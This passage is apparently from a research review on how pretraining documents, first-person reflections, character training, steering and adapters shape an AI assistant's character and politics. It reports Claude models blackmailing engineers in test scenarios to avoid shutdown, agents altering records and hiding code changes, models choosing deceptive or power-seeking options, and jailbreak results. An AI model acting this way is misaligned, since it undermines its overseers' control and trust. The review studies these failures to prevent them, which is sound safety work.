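Fiction about good AIs helped much less. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They suggest this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, and seldom show an AI making a high-stakes choice. A developer who wants an assistant to stay civil in political arguments should therefore probably write documents about political arguments rather than about a generally pleasant AI.

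### Effects after post-training and the best time to add documents

All four models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then on preferences between pairs of answers. The model with aligned examples stayed at about 9%, while the unfiltered model improved only to 34%. This comparison may slightly understate what post-training can do, because its safety examples mostly covered misuse and toxicity, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. OLMo 2 7B, another team's open model, scored 7.7% with the same prompt, so adding aligned examples isn't the only way to get a low score.

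Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily in a model that already represents it, as Li and colleagues argued for toxic text.

The result depended on when the team added the bad examples. When they added them only in midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned option 67% of the time. Another version, trained on them in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of base-model training, chose it 74% of the time. After post-training, with no system prompt, both versions still chose it about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model.

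Aligned examples also had a larger effect on the base model when they were added late. Adding them in midtraining lowered the rate to 6.0%, and adding them in the last 1% of training lowered it to 0.9%, both with about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. After post-training, with no system prompt, the model trained on them throughout scored 13.2%, the midtraining version 24.2% and the last-1% version 15.2%. Developers could therefore add such documents to an existing base model without pretraining it again.

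The effect also persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. When the team trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' misalignment rates stayed about the same.

### Personality, bad advice and ability

Deceiving developers is an antisocial trait, but the main questions tested it only in situations that are specific to AI systems. The researchers also gave the models a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, covering Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy as well as five ordinary traits. In one question, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business in revenge. Two of the possible replies suggest hacking the business or spreading rumours about it.

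The results for the base models are unclear. According to the study's text, aligned examples lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but according to a figure caption, a model trained on misaligned examples had the lowest scores on the dark traits. Post-training then removed most of the differences. Scores on the five ordinary traits barely varied, and Tice and colleagues conclude that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. Teaching an assistant not to resist shutdown doesn't necessarily make it kind to people.

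The documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining corpora gave consistent protection.

Some of the published answers from these models are political. After training on risky financial advice, the model with aligned examples was asked what it would do as ruler of the world and recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity". After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model wrote that society should strictly enforce gender roles and that men should hold most decision-making power. These answers hint at a link between traits and viewpoint, in which training on bad medical or financial advice leads to authoritarian and sexist opinions, in models whose pretraining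 is fully documented. However, the samples were hand-picked, the questions invited political answers, and the team did not count how often the models gave such opinions or compare them with other political positions.

Adding the aligned documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% with aligned examples throughout training and 47% with late ones. With examples throughout, a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55% and an easy science test from 85% to 74%, while instruction-following didn't change. With late examples, one of the largest losses was on MMLU, which fell from 53% to 47%. The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so it can't say how much of the difference is due to chance.

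### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

Most of these documents describe AI systems from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead had the assistant comment on ordinary documents during pretraining. They published the full paper in August 2026, after releasing early results from a smaller model.

They first ran a classifier over a corpus of 500 billion tokens and selected every document it labelled harmful, plus an equal volume of harmless ones. Together these made up about 10% of the documents. They then gave a language model the text of each selected document up to a random point, and it wrote a short first-person reflection on that text. The model followed a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and consent, and cited any that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they added only about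 0.55% to the training text.

The researchers put a special token before each reflection and later used the same token to open the assistant's turn in conversations. The model thus learned to write the document in its author's voice and the reflection in the assistant's. To keep the two voices separate, the researchers prevented the model from using the reflection when it predicted the rest of the document. Otherwise it might have learned that people who write hateful posts tend to interrupt them with moral comments. The researchers also didn't train the model to predict the token itself, so that it wouldn't learn to start commenting unprompted.

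The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one model had reflections throughout pretraining, one had them only in midtraining, and one had them in both. An ordinary model had no reflections, and a filtered model was trained without the harmful documents. All the models were then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answered in the style of the reflections.

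The larger model with reflections throughout scored 66.7% on a test of whether it chose actions consistent with the constitution, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary one and 25% for guessing. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, it chose the risky option 18 points less often. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Deception was among the categories that improved most. The exception was resisting correction by humans, where the ordinary model did best.

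Adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve scores on the dilemmas. In the smaller model, adding them throughout training raised the score by only about two points. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with model size, which is plausible, but they have results for only two sizes.

The filtered model showed no comparable improvement either, but the classifier used to filter its data was poor. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents that had received the highest harm score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and classified 61% as harmless. Much of the removed text was therefore ordinary, so the result is weak evidence about what a good filter would do.

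In smaller experiments, third-person comments and neutral summaries gave scores close to the ordinary model's on the constitution test. Commenting only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, also worked worse than commenting on both. The benefit seems to come from the assistant expressing its own judgement about good and bad text, not just from adding clean prose to the corpus.

The versions had similar ability at both sizes, apart from a small drop in the larger models with midtraining reflections. The models with reflections were no more likely to refuse harmless requests. The main drawback was the compute needed to write the reflections, about 13,000 processor-hours, compared with about 6,300 to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model.

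### Persona binding

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues implies that a good character in the pretraining text is useful only if post-training selects it, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Before post-training, the larger model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the ordinary one scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after both had learned from the same conversations. The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on those conversations matching the reflections in style and content.

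To check that the values came from pretraining, the researchers repeated the post-training without any conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. They then used prompts that would normally lead the model to cite that article. Averaged over five such articles, the model with reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, though it never cited one of the five. The ordinary model cited none of them because they had never appeared in its training data. The test shows that something learned only from reflections can appear in the assistant's answers. But it measured only whether the model cited an article, which is easier than acting on it.

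The binding was also fragile. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing, or replaced the usual conversation format with a plain one, all the models became easy to attack. The models with reflections lost the most, although those trained on reflections throughout kept their lead on the constitution test and the dilemmas. Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in a small amount of the original safety data brought the rate back to about 2%.

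Political fine-tuning could weaken the binding in the same way, particularly if the new answers don't sound like the assistant. This would fit Graham and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers made it much less extreme when the answers were written in ChatGPT's usual style.

### How strong the evidence against jailbreaks is

Minder and colleagues also tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. In early results from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was 1.7% with reflections throughout, 63% lower than the ordinary model's. One reader objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so it wasn't clear from the data that reflections from the start were better than reflections in midtraining, or that filtering made a model worse. The reader also pointed out that success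 rates on some tests were already close to zero. On one set of persuasive attacks, the rate was 0% for both the ordinary model and the one with reflections throughout, and the other versions seemed worse only because theirs was 6%.

The researchers added error bars and accepted that some intervals overlapped, but thought the signal was still clear. They gave more weight to each model's worst result, since an attacker needs only one method that works. When the reader replied that the worst result depended on the same 6%, the researchers agreed that the tests were close to saturated and said they were looking for better ones.

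The full paper uses eight sets of attacks, including stronger ones. On most of them, an attack counts as successful if any of five attempts works. By this stricter measure, the smaller models' average attack success rates ranged from 13.9% to 19.4%. When the researchers replaced the persona-style conversations in post-training with ordinary answers to the same prompts, the range rose to 35.1% to 43.7%, so for these models the style of the post-training answers mattered more than whether the pretraining text contained reflections. For the larger model with reflections both throughout and in midtraining, the same replacement raised attack success from 12% to 39%.

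All the versions with reflections still resisted attacks better than the ordinary and filtered models. But reflections in midtraining alone worked as well as reflections throughout, or slightly better, which contradicts the early result that the reader had doubted. Success rates on two of the eight sets also remain near the floor, below 1%. The case for starting early now depends on the constitution test and the dilemmas, and the intervals for those cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

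### Changing the assistant's viewpoint

Tice and colleagues measured how models expect an AI to act, and Minder and colleagues measured values and resistance to attack. Neither team trained its models towards a political position and then looked for cruelty or deception, so neither study tested whether a developer can change a model's viewpoint without changing its conduct.

A well-behaved assistant persona might not persist after such a change. Suppose that a finished model is 95% likely to respond as a civil assistant and 5% likely to respond as one of the people in the invented corpus. The developer trains it on an answer that supports B. Every B person would give that answer and no A person would. If the documents about the assistant always showed it staying neutral, the model might assign only a 1% probability to the assistant giving that answer. The answer is then strong evidence that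 one of the people from the corpus is speaking. The probability of that rises from 5% to 72%, and the chance of hostility rises to 29%.

Now suppose the documents had shown the assistant arguing for either side when asked, so that the model gave it a 50% chance of choosing the B answer. The probability that a person is speaking would stay at 5%, and the chance of hostility would be 2%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that documents about a strictly neutral assistant could leave the link between politics and hostility in place if a developer later wants to change the assistant's politics. The documents need to show the assistant holding, or at least arguing for, the new position without becoming hostile.

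### A proposal for even-handed reflections

Reflections could be adapted to this purpose. The following is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The developer would first need to choose documents differently from Minder and colleagues, who annotated all the harmful documents and an equal volume of harmless ones. If a developer did the same in the invented corpus, using hostility as the measure of harm and assuming documents of equal length, 61% of the annotated B documents would receive critical reflections, compared with 37% of the annotated A ones. The model could learn that the assistant disapproves of B. Choosing 100 documents from each combination of viewpoint and hostility would make both figures 50%. The developer should do this separately for each issue, since hostility on X varied so much between issues.

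Each reflection should judge how the author treats people and leave the author's position alone. For the tiler who wanted employers to check papers and called the workers leeches, it might read:

> He has lost work himself, and he wants employers fined for hiring people without papers. That is a fair thing to argue for. I wouldn't call the workers leeches, because they were looking for a job, as he was.

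An author on the other side who used the same kind of insult should receive the same kind of criticism:

> She wants these checks scrapped because they frighten families she knows. That is a fair thing to argue for. I wouldn't call the people who support the checks parasites, and some of them have lost work.

Civil documents, including blunt ones, should receive approval on the same terms, so that the model doesn't learn to judge conduct by tone. Polite documents that lie or demean people should receive criticism. When a view is itself cruel, as in Grok's answer about camps, writing the reflection requires judging the position.

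The constitution would need some changes too. The one Minder and colleagues used treats dismissing climate harm as a violation and acknowledging systemic disadvantage as an affirmation of equality. A reflection that follows these articles could criticise a courteous conservative essay for its position. In their guidelines, they instructed the writing model to "map the disagreement rather than take a side" on contested political issues. But their rubric for checking reflections covered only relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution and tone, not political balance. A developer could add a score for balance by giving the writing model pairs of documents that differ only in viewpoint and counting how often it criticises each side.

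Reflections alone would teach the assistant to comment on other people's arguments. To show the assistant making its own arguments, the developer could add documents like those Tice and colleagues used, in which an AI argues for A or for B on request, accurately and without contempt. Arguments for the two sides should be equally common and equally forceful.

A small trial could compare four models: one with these additions, an ordinary one, one with neutral summaries of the same documents, and one with reflections chosen by the original method. Minder and colleagues used about 790 processor-hours to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so training all four twice would take about 6,300, plus whatever is needed to write the text. The team would then fine-tune and test each model as in the trial proposed for reweighting. It should also check that every model's viewpoint moved by a similar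 amount, because a model whose politics barely changed would stay civil even if the link between viewpoint and antisocial traits had not weakened.

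## How post-training compares as a way to set character

Developers who want to change an assistant's character usually do it in post-training, because pretraining a model again costs far more. Four tests of controllability are useful for comparing post-training with changing the corpus. The method should give the model the intended trait and leave its other traits alone. The change should survive later training and pressure from users, and the developer should be able to revise it cheaply. Few methods pass all four. A system prompt costs almost nothing to revise, for example, but the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's outbursts affected its tone and conduct along with its politics.

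### Which stage sets a model's politics

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. She gave both versions 84 sentence openings to complete and measured each version's activity along a partisan direction she had found earlier using tweets by members of Congress.

The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described the policy or listed arguments from both sides. Its scores had a range of 0.40, compared with 1.75 for the base model. Tam also identified five internal features that respond to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of the prompts activated these features in the base model, but none did in the post-trained one.

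Tam then turned individual features up while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model kept explaining what they were designed to do. She concludes that post-training leaves a model's partisan knowledge in place but cuts its connection to what the model writes.

The word "cuts" is probably too strong, because her earlier experiments reversed some of the post-trained model's stances by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. The base model's scores are also hard to interpret because she found the direction in the post-trained version. Still, the difference in the text is clear, at least for this one model.

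The feature that contributed most to the post-trained model's remaining partisan score responds to numbered points, citations and formal language. It counts as slightly Republican because Republicans used that style more often in the tweets. A political probe can therefore score text as partisan because of the style that post-training teaches, even when the text takes no side.

Post-training can also add political content, since Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's example conversations leaned left even more than its pretraining text.

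### Which stage sets other values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, through the training of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers used 43,960 questions that each make a model choose implicitly between two values. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used these judgements to rank the values at each stage. The ranking changed most when the model learned from example conversations and from preferences between pairs of answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed it much less, possibly because it rewarded only answers that could be checked automatically.

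The example conversations made the model give more weight to safety, but the preference training then made it give less. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model to prefer the more harmless of two answers, and it still became less safe. Even the preferred answers in that dataset were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. A developer can therefore fail to instil a trait with data that seems to encourage it.

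These results seem to conflict with the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that preference training did the most to reduce evil and sycophancy in the same model. However, they measured how strongly the model expressed a trait when they pushed its internal activity towards that trait, while the values study measured the model's priorities in ordinary answers. A model could become harder to turn malicious and also more willing to help with a risky request, so a developer should test for both.

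The values also tended to move together, mostly along two directions, one from safe to unsafe and one from emotion to logic. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B on bad medical, financial or sports advice, its values shifted in much the same way each time. This makes it harder to change one trait without changing the others. The study did not test whether political viewpoint moves with these values.

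More encouragingly, the researchers could predict the direction of many value changes better than chance from the model's internal response to the training data, and 1% of the data gave similar predictions. A developer could use little compute to preview the changes before training, though the preview wouldn't show how large they would be.

### How firmly post-training fixes a viewpoint

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok. They gave each model either no persona or one of twelve political personas in the system prompt, and asked it 70 political questions ten times under each condition. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either.

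The personas account for a large share of the variation partly because they were designed to range from moderate to hardline on both sides. But if post-training had firmly fixed a model's politics, the model would have refused the personas or barely shifted its position, and differences between models would have explained more of the variation. A viewpoint set in post-training therefore seems to be a default that a system prompt can easily replace.

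A model's default viewpoint is fairly stable when nobody tells the model to adopt a different one. In *PoliticsBench*, no model's overall score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale over four stages of role-play.

Prompting reaches a political target easily by these measures. But Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect effects on traits outside their political test, so their results don't show whether the hardline personas were also crueller.

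### Character training

Character training is post-training that gives an assistant a personality. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use it but don't publish the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released an open version and used it to give each of three small models 11 personas.

For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, while the smaller model they were training answered the same questions without it. The smaller model then learned to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, it wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and they trained it on this text.

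Maiya and colleagues checked whether the models had acquired the intended traits by repeatedly asking them to adopt one of two traits without saying which, then having another model guess the choice from the answer. These guesses were used to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a constitution for a loving persona, so models with different pretraining ended up with similar characters.

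The training also suppressed traits opposed to the desired ones, although the constitutions described only what the developers wanted. This is useful when, for example, training for kindness also reduces cruelty. But a constitution that stated political positions might also instill other traits that the model associates with those positions. None of the 11 personas was political, so this remains untested.

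The new characters were robust. The researchers started conversations with an answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A classifier recognised the intended persona with an F1 score of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without training on the reflections and self-conversations, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84. When told to stop role-playing, the trained models also stayed in character better than models given a character by a system prompt.

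Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability, except in a deliberately malicious persona, but their results are less clear. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48% with two benign personas. The other two models' scores changed less on this test, and Qwen's score on a reasoning test rose by more than ten points. Still, a developer who wants a kind assistant should check that it hasn't become less truthful.

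It is less certain whether a trained character would survive later training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models from four families gave repeated ratings while answering as various personas. Fine-tuning on secure code, which is harmless, made these ratings 60% less consistent on average. Most of the inconsistent answers varied by only one point on the scale, so the personas had become noisier rather than turning into different characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced consistency by 75% and caused larger swings in the ratings.

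Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may also weaken personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that the performance of models trained this way varies less with the persona they adopt on such tasks, but that the models can become worse at staying in character. A developer who sets a model's character and then trains it heavily on mathematics should therefore measure the character again.

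### Training on reasons for good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when its models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. These scenarios are honeypots, tests that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced temptations similar to those in three honeypot tests and did not give in. Average misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second set it explained why more often.

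Training on conversations in which the assistant helps a user think through an ethical dilemma worked even better. Three million tokens of these conversations did about as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and better on a broader assessment of conduct. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, since misconduct was 19% without that step.

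These results suggest that developers could change a model's conduct with few resources, and that the change could extend to subjects outside the training data. A developer training a model to argue for viewpoint B might include answers that explain why opponents deserve fair treatment, as well as examples of polite argument. However, Kutasov and colleagues didn't change the model's politics, so they didn't test whether this conduct would persist after such a change.

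Claude's good conduct also depended partly on its name. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. A company that relaunched an assistant with a new name and new politics might therefore lose some of its good behaviour.

Training against one kind of bad behaviour may also leave others unchanged. After training on scenarios like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. In a follow-up that simulated other kinds of work, Anthropic describes agents altering records and hiding a code change.

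### Persona vectors and inoculation prompts

Training data sometimes contains both a trait the developer wants and one they don't. Two methods try to stop a model from learning the unwanted trait by inducing it artificially during fine-tuning. Preventative steering adds a persona vector, such as the direction for evil, to the model's activations while it trains. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction to behave badly. The developer removes the vector or instruction after training.

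This makes sense if training examples are evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to a hostile character. A hostile character would give a particular cruel answer 80% of the time, and a civil character would give it 1% of the time. Training on that answer raises the probability of a hostile character to 81%. If the prompt had asked for cruelty and a civil character would then give the same answer 60% of the time, the probability would rise only to 7%.

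Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers that were moderately or intensely evil. They scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were from 0 to 100. They also trained the model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, to see whether it could learn that harmless habit from the same text.

| Result after fine-tuning | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
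|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score, moderate data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score, intense data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Capital letters learned | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

The capital letters are a rough stand-in for political viewpoint. A developer who fine-tunes on one side's posts wants the model to learn that side's positions but not its insults. Here, defences that removed about two-thirds of the evil from the intense data also removed about half of the harmless capitals habit. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil, but also the capitals. A viewpoint could be easier or harder to preserve, since it affects what a text claims and not just how it looks.

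The methods differed more when the model was already evil. When such a model was trained further on intensely evil data, preventative steering left its score 61 points lower than training without a defence, while inoculation made almost no difference. Inoculation worked better with one fixed prompt than with a prompt chosen at random from three, but its effect on an existing trait was still modest.

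Grant and colleagues partly explain this by measuring which way each training example pushes the model's activity. With no defence, the examples pushed it towards evil. Inoculation brought that push close to zero, while preventative steering reversed it. Inoculation may therefore stop fine-tuning from strengthening a link between viewpoint and hostility, but leave in place any link the model learned in pretraining. Preventative steering might weaken an existing link, but the evil in these models came from earlier fine-tuning, which may be easier to undo than pretraining.

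The choice of weights to train also matters. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes fine-tuning five models on unsafe data, sometimes changing only three consecutive layers. Unsafe behaviour in the training domain came with more unsafe behaviour elsewhere when training changed earlier layers than when it changed deeper ones. A developer might be able to limit side effects by training only the deeper layers, though this hasn't been shown for politics.

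### Keeping the model close to its assistant persona

Another approach stops the model from drifting into a different character without changing its weights. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and recorded their average internal activity in each. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant to get the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual persona.

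The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about the nature of AI. Qwen was also more likely to answer a harmful question after drifting from the persona. At about the same distance from it, the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If *h* is the model's activity in a layer, *v* is the axis and τ is the minimum, they replace *h* with

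h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

This method does nothing while the model is above the minimum and moves it back when it falls below. Applied to several layers, it cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But these jailbreaks had worked at least 65% of the time before, so a cut of that size would still leave more than a quarter of them working.

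Steering is easy to adjust because it needs no further training, but it could change a model's viewpoint as well as its conduct. In one published example, Llama played an environmental extremist and recommended vandalism and cyberattacks. Steering it towards the assistant persona made it recommend boycotts and reports to regulators instead, which improved its conduct and left its position much the same. In another example, Llama played a writer who wanted to subjugate women. Steering made it argue for education and against bias, which changed its viewpoint too, because the cruelty was part of that viewpoint.

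"Moderate" was among the traits closest to Gemma's default assistant, and "zealot" was among the roles furthest from it. These are only selected examples, and the researchers did not measure political position. If a developer wanted an assistant with firm political views, keeping it close to its usual persona might make those views milder.

### Training the base model beneath a frozen adapter

A small experiment in 2026 tried to change the links between traits directly. It used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. Normally, the model's weights stay fixed while the adapter is trained. The researcher instead froze an adapter that produced one trait and trained the model underneath it.

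The researcher first used the method to link writing in capitals with a love of owls in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was trained to express a love of owls while an adapter made it write in capitals, and to answer normally with the adapter removed. Afterwards, several ways of making the model write in capitals also brought out the love of owls, including a few examples in the prompt and a newly trained adapter. A system prompt asking for capitals did not bring it out strongly, so developers who test only with system prompts may miss such a link.

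The researcher then tried to remove the links behind emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, froze it, and then trained the underlying model on ordinary non-medical prompts, alternating between batches with and without the adapter attached. In both cases, the target was the original model's behaviour. The model learned to cancel the adapter's broad effects while still behaving normally without it.

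After five rounds, the researcher fine-tuned both the resulting model and the original model on three kinds of bad advice. The table shows how often each then misbehaved on questions about the subject of the fine-tuning data and on unrelated questions.

| Bad advice | Same subject, before | Same subject, after | Unrelated, before | Unrelated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56% | 46% | 26% | 11% |
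| Financial | 90.3% | 91.9% | 50.9% | 26% |
| Sports | 89.5% | 90.8% | 21.5% | 8.9% |

Broad misalignment fell by about half or more in every case, although the procedure had used only medical advice. The model still learned the narrow financial and sports behaviour almost exactly as before. A developer would want the same pattern in politics, with the model learning the intended viewpoint but less of the unwanted hostility. By comparison, when Nadaf blocked the directions behind emergent misalignment during training, the model couldn't learn the narrow behaviour either.

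In a political version, a developer could freeze an adapter trained on one side's economics answers and train the underlying model to stay civil on other subjects. If the developer wanted the viewpoint to extend to those subjects, the training targets would need to express it civilly. Training towards the original model's answers would remove the political shift along with any hostility. The developer would then repeat the process for the other side.

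The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model for the misalignment test. It did not test politics or check for damage to the model's other behavior. But it suggests that developers may be able to weaken an unwanted link without pretraining the model again.

### The dispute over leverage

Alignment researchers disagree about how much the pretraining corpus matters once post-training begins. Some argue that adding or removing documents makes a good persona only slightly more likely than a bad one, and that post-training then shifts the odds far more. They estimate the effect of the corpus at perhaps a couple of bits of evidence, and two bits would multiply the odds by four. If a civil character were three times as likely as a hostile one to give each of 20 independent training examples, those examples together would multiply the odds by more than three billion.

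The calculation holds only for examples on which the two characters would behave differently. A polite racist and a polite economist might give identical answers about tax or cookery, so training on those answers wouldn't favor either character. The pretraining corpus may then determine which one the model shows when someone asks about immigration. Training also doesn't update a model exactly as the calculation assumes.

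Several results show that post-training can strongly affect a model's character. Character training gave similar personalities to models with different pretraining, and Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced misconduct with only 3 million tokens of advice, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Even if changing the pretraining data produced a better character, a developer could revise post-training many more times for the same cost.

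The opposing view is that post-training is shallow and works with characters the model already has. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found early trait directions that still steered the finished assistant, which supports this view. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions separating personas were almost identical in Gemma before and after post-training. But they ran the same text through both versions, which may have made the two look more alike. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona.

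These positions are partly compatible, because a model can inherit its whole range of characters from pretraining and post-training can still make one of them much more likely. The evidence for inherited directions shows that other characters remain available, but not how often the model will adopt one. The results on prompting and persona drift raise more doubt about post-training, because they show the model departing from its default character during use. The frozen-adapter experiment complicates the case for setting character through pretraining, since it changed how traits spread together without changing the pretraining data.

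The effects of data methods don't always last either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a finished Llama model on documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. This model scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40.4% for a version trained on conversations about animal welfare. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations, so the initial gap doesn't show that documents are inherently better.

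This conflicts with the lasting effects that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they trained on their documents after post-training, while Tice and colleagues did so before it. If so, a developer who wants documents to have a lasting effect on a model's character should train the base model on them.

Although the documents mentioned only animals, they also made the model more compassionate towards people. A control model trained on documents about urban density improved less. So links between traits can be useful. A developer who tried to separate all traits might no longer be able to teach kindness in one setting and have it spread to others.

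### Using both together

The strongest results come from combining the approaches. Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, then trained it on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues found that fiction about good AIs helped much less, but many of the stories in the Kutasov study also narrated the character's reasoning.

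The team also prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One was trained only on general conversations and tasks. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those were then trained on higher-quality conversations about safety or the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents and the better conversations persisted and added to one another.

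Minder and colleagues' persona binding is another combination. The model learns a character from the reflections, and post-training conversations are used to select that character. In their main mixture, a tenth of those conversations were about safety.

The even-handed documents and reflections proposed for politics would likewise need matching conversations in post-training. The developer would also have to check that the model treated the character as its own. After Anthropic's constitutional training, models still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so they had not fully adopted Claude's character.
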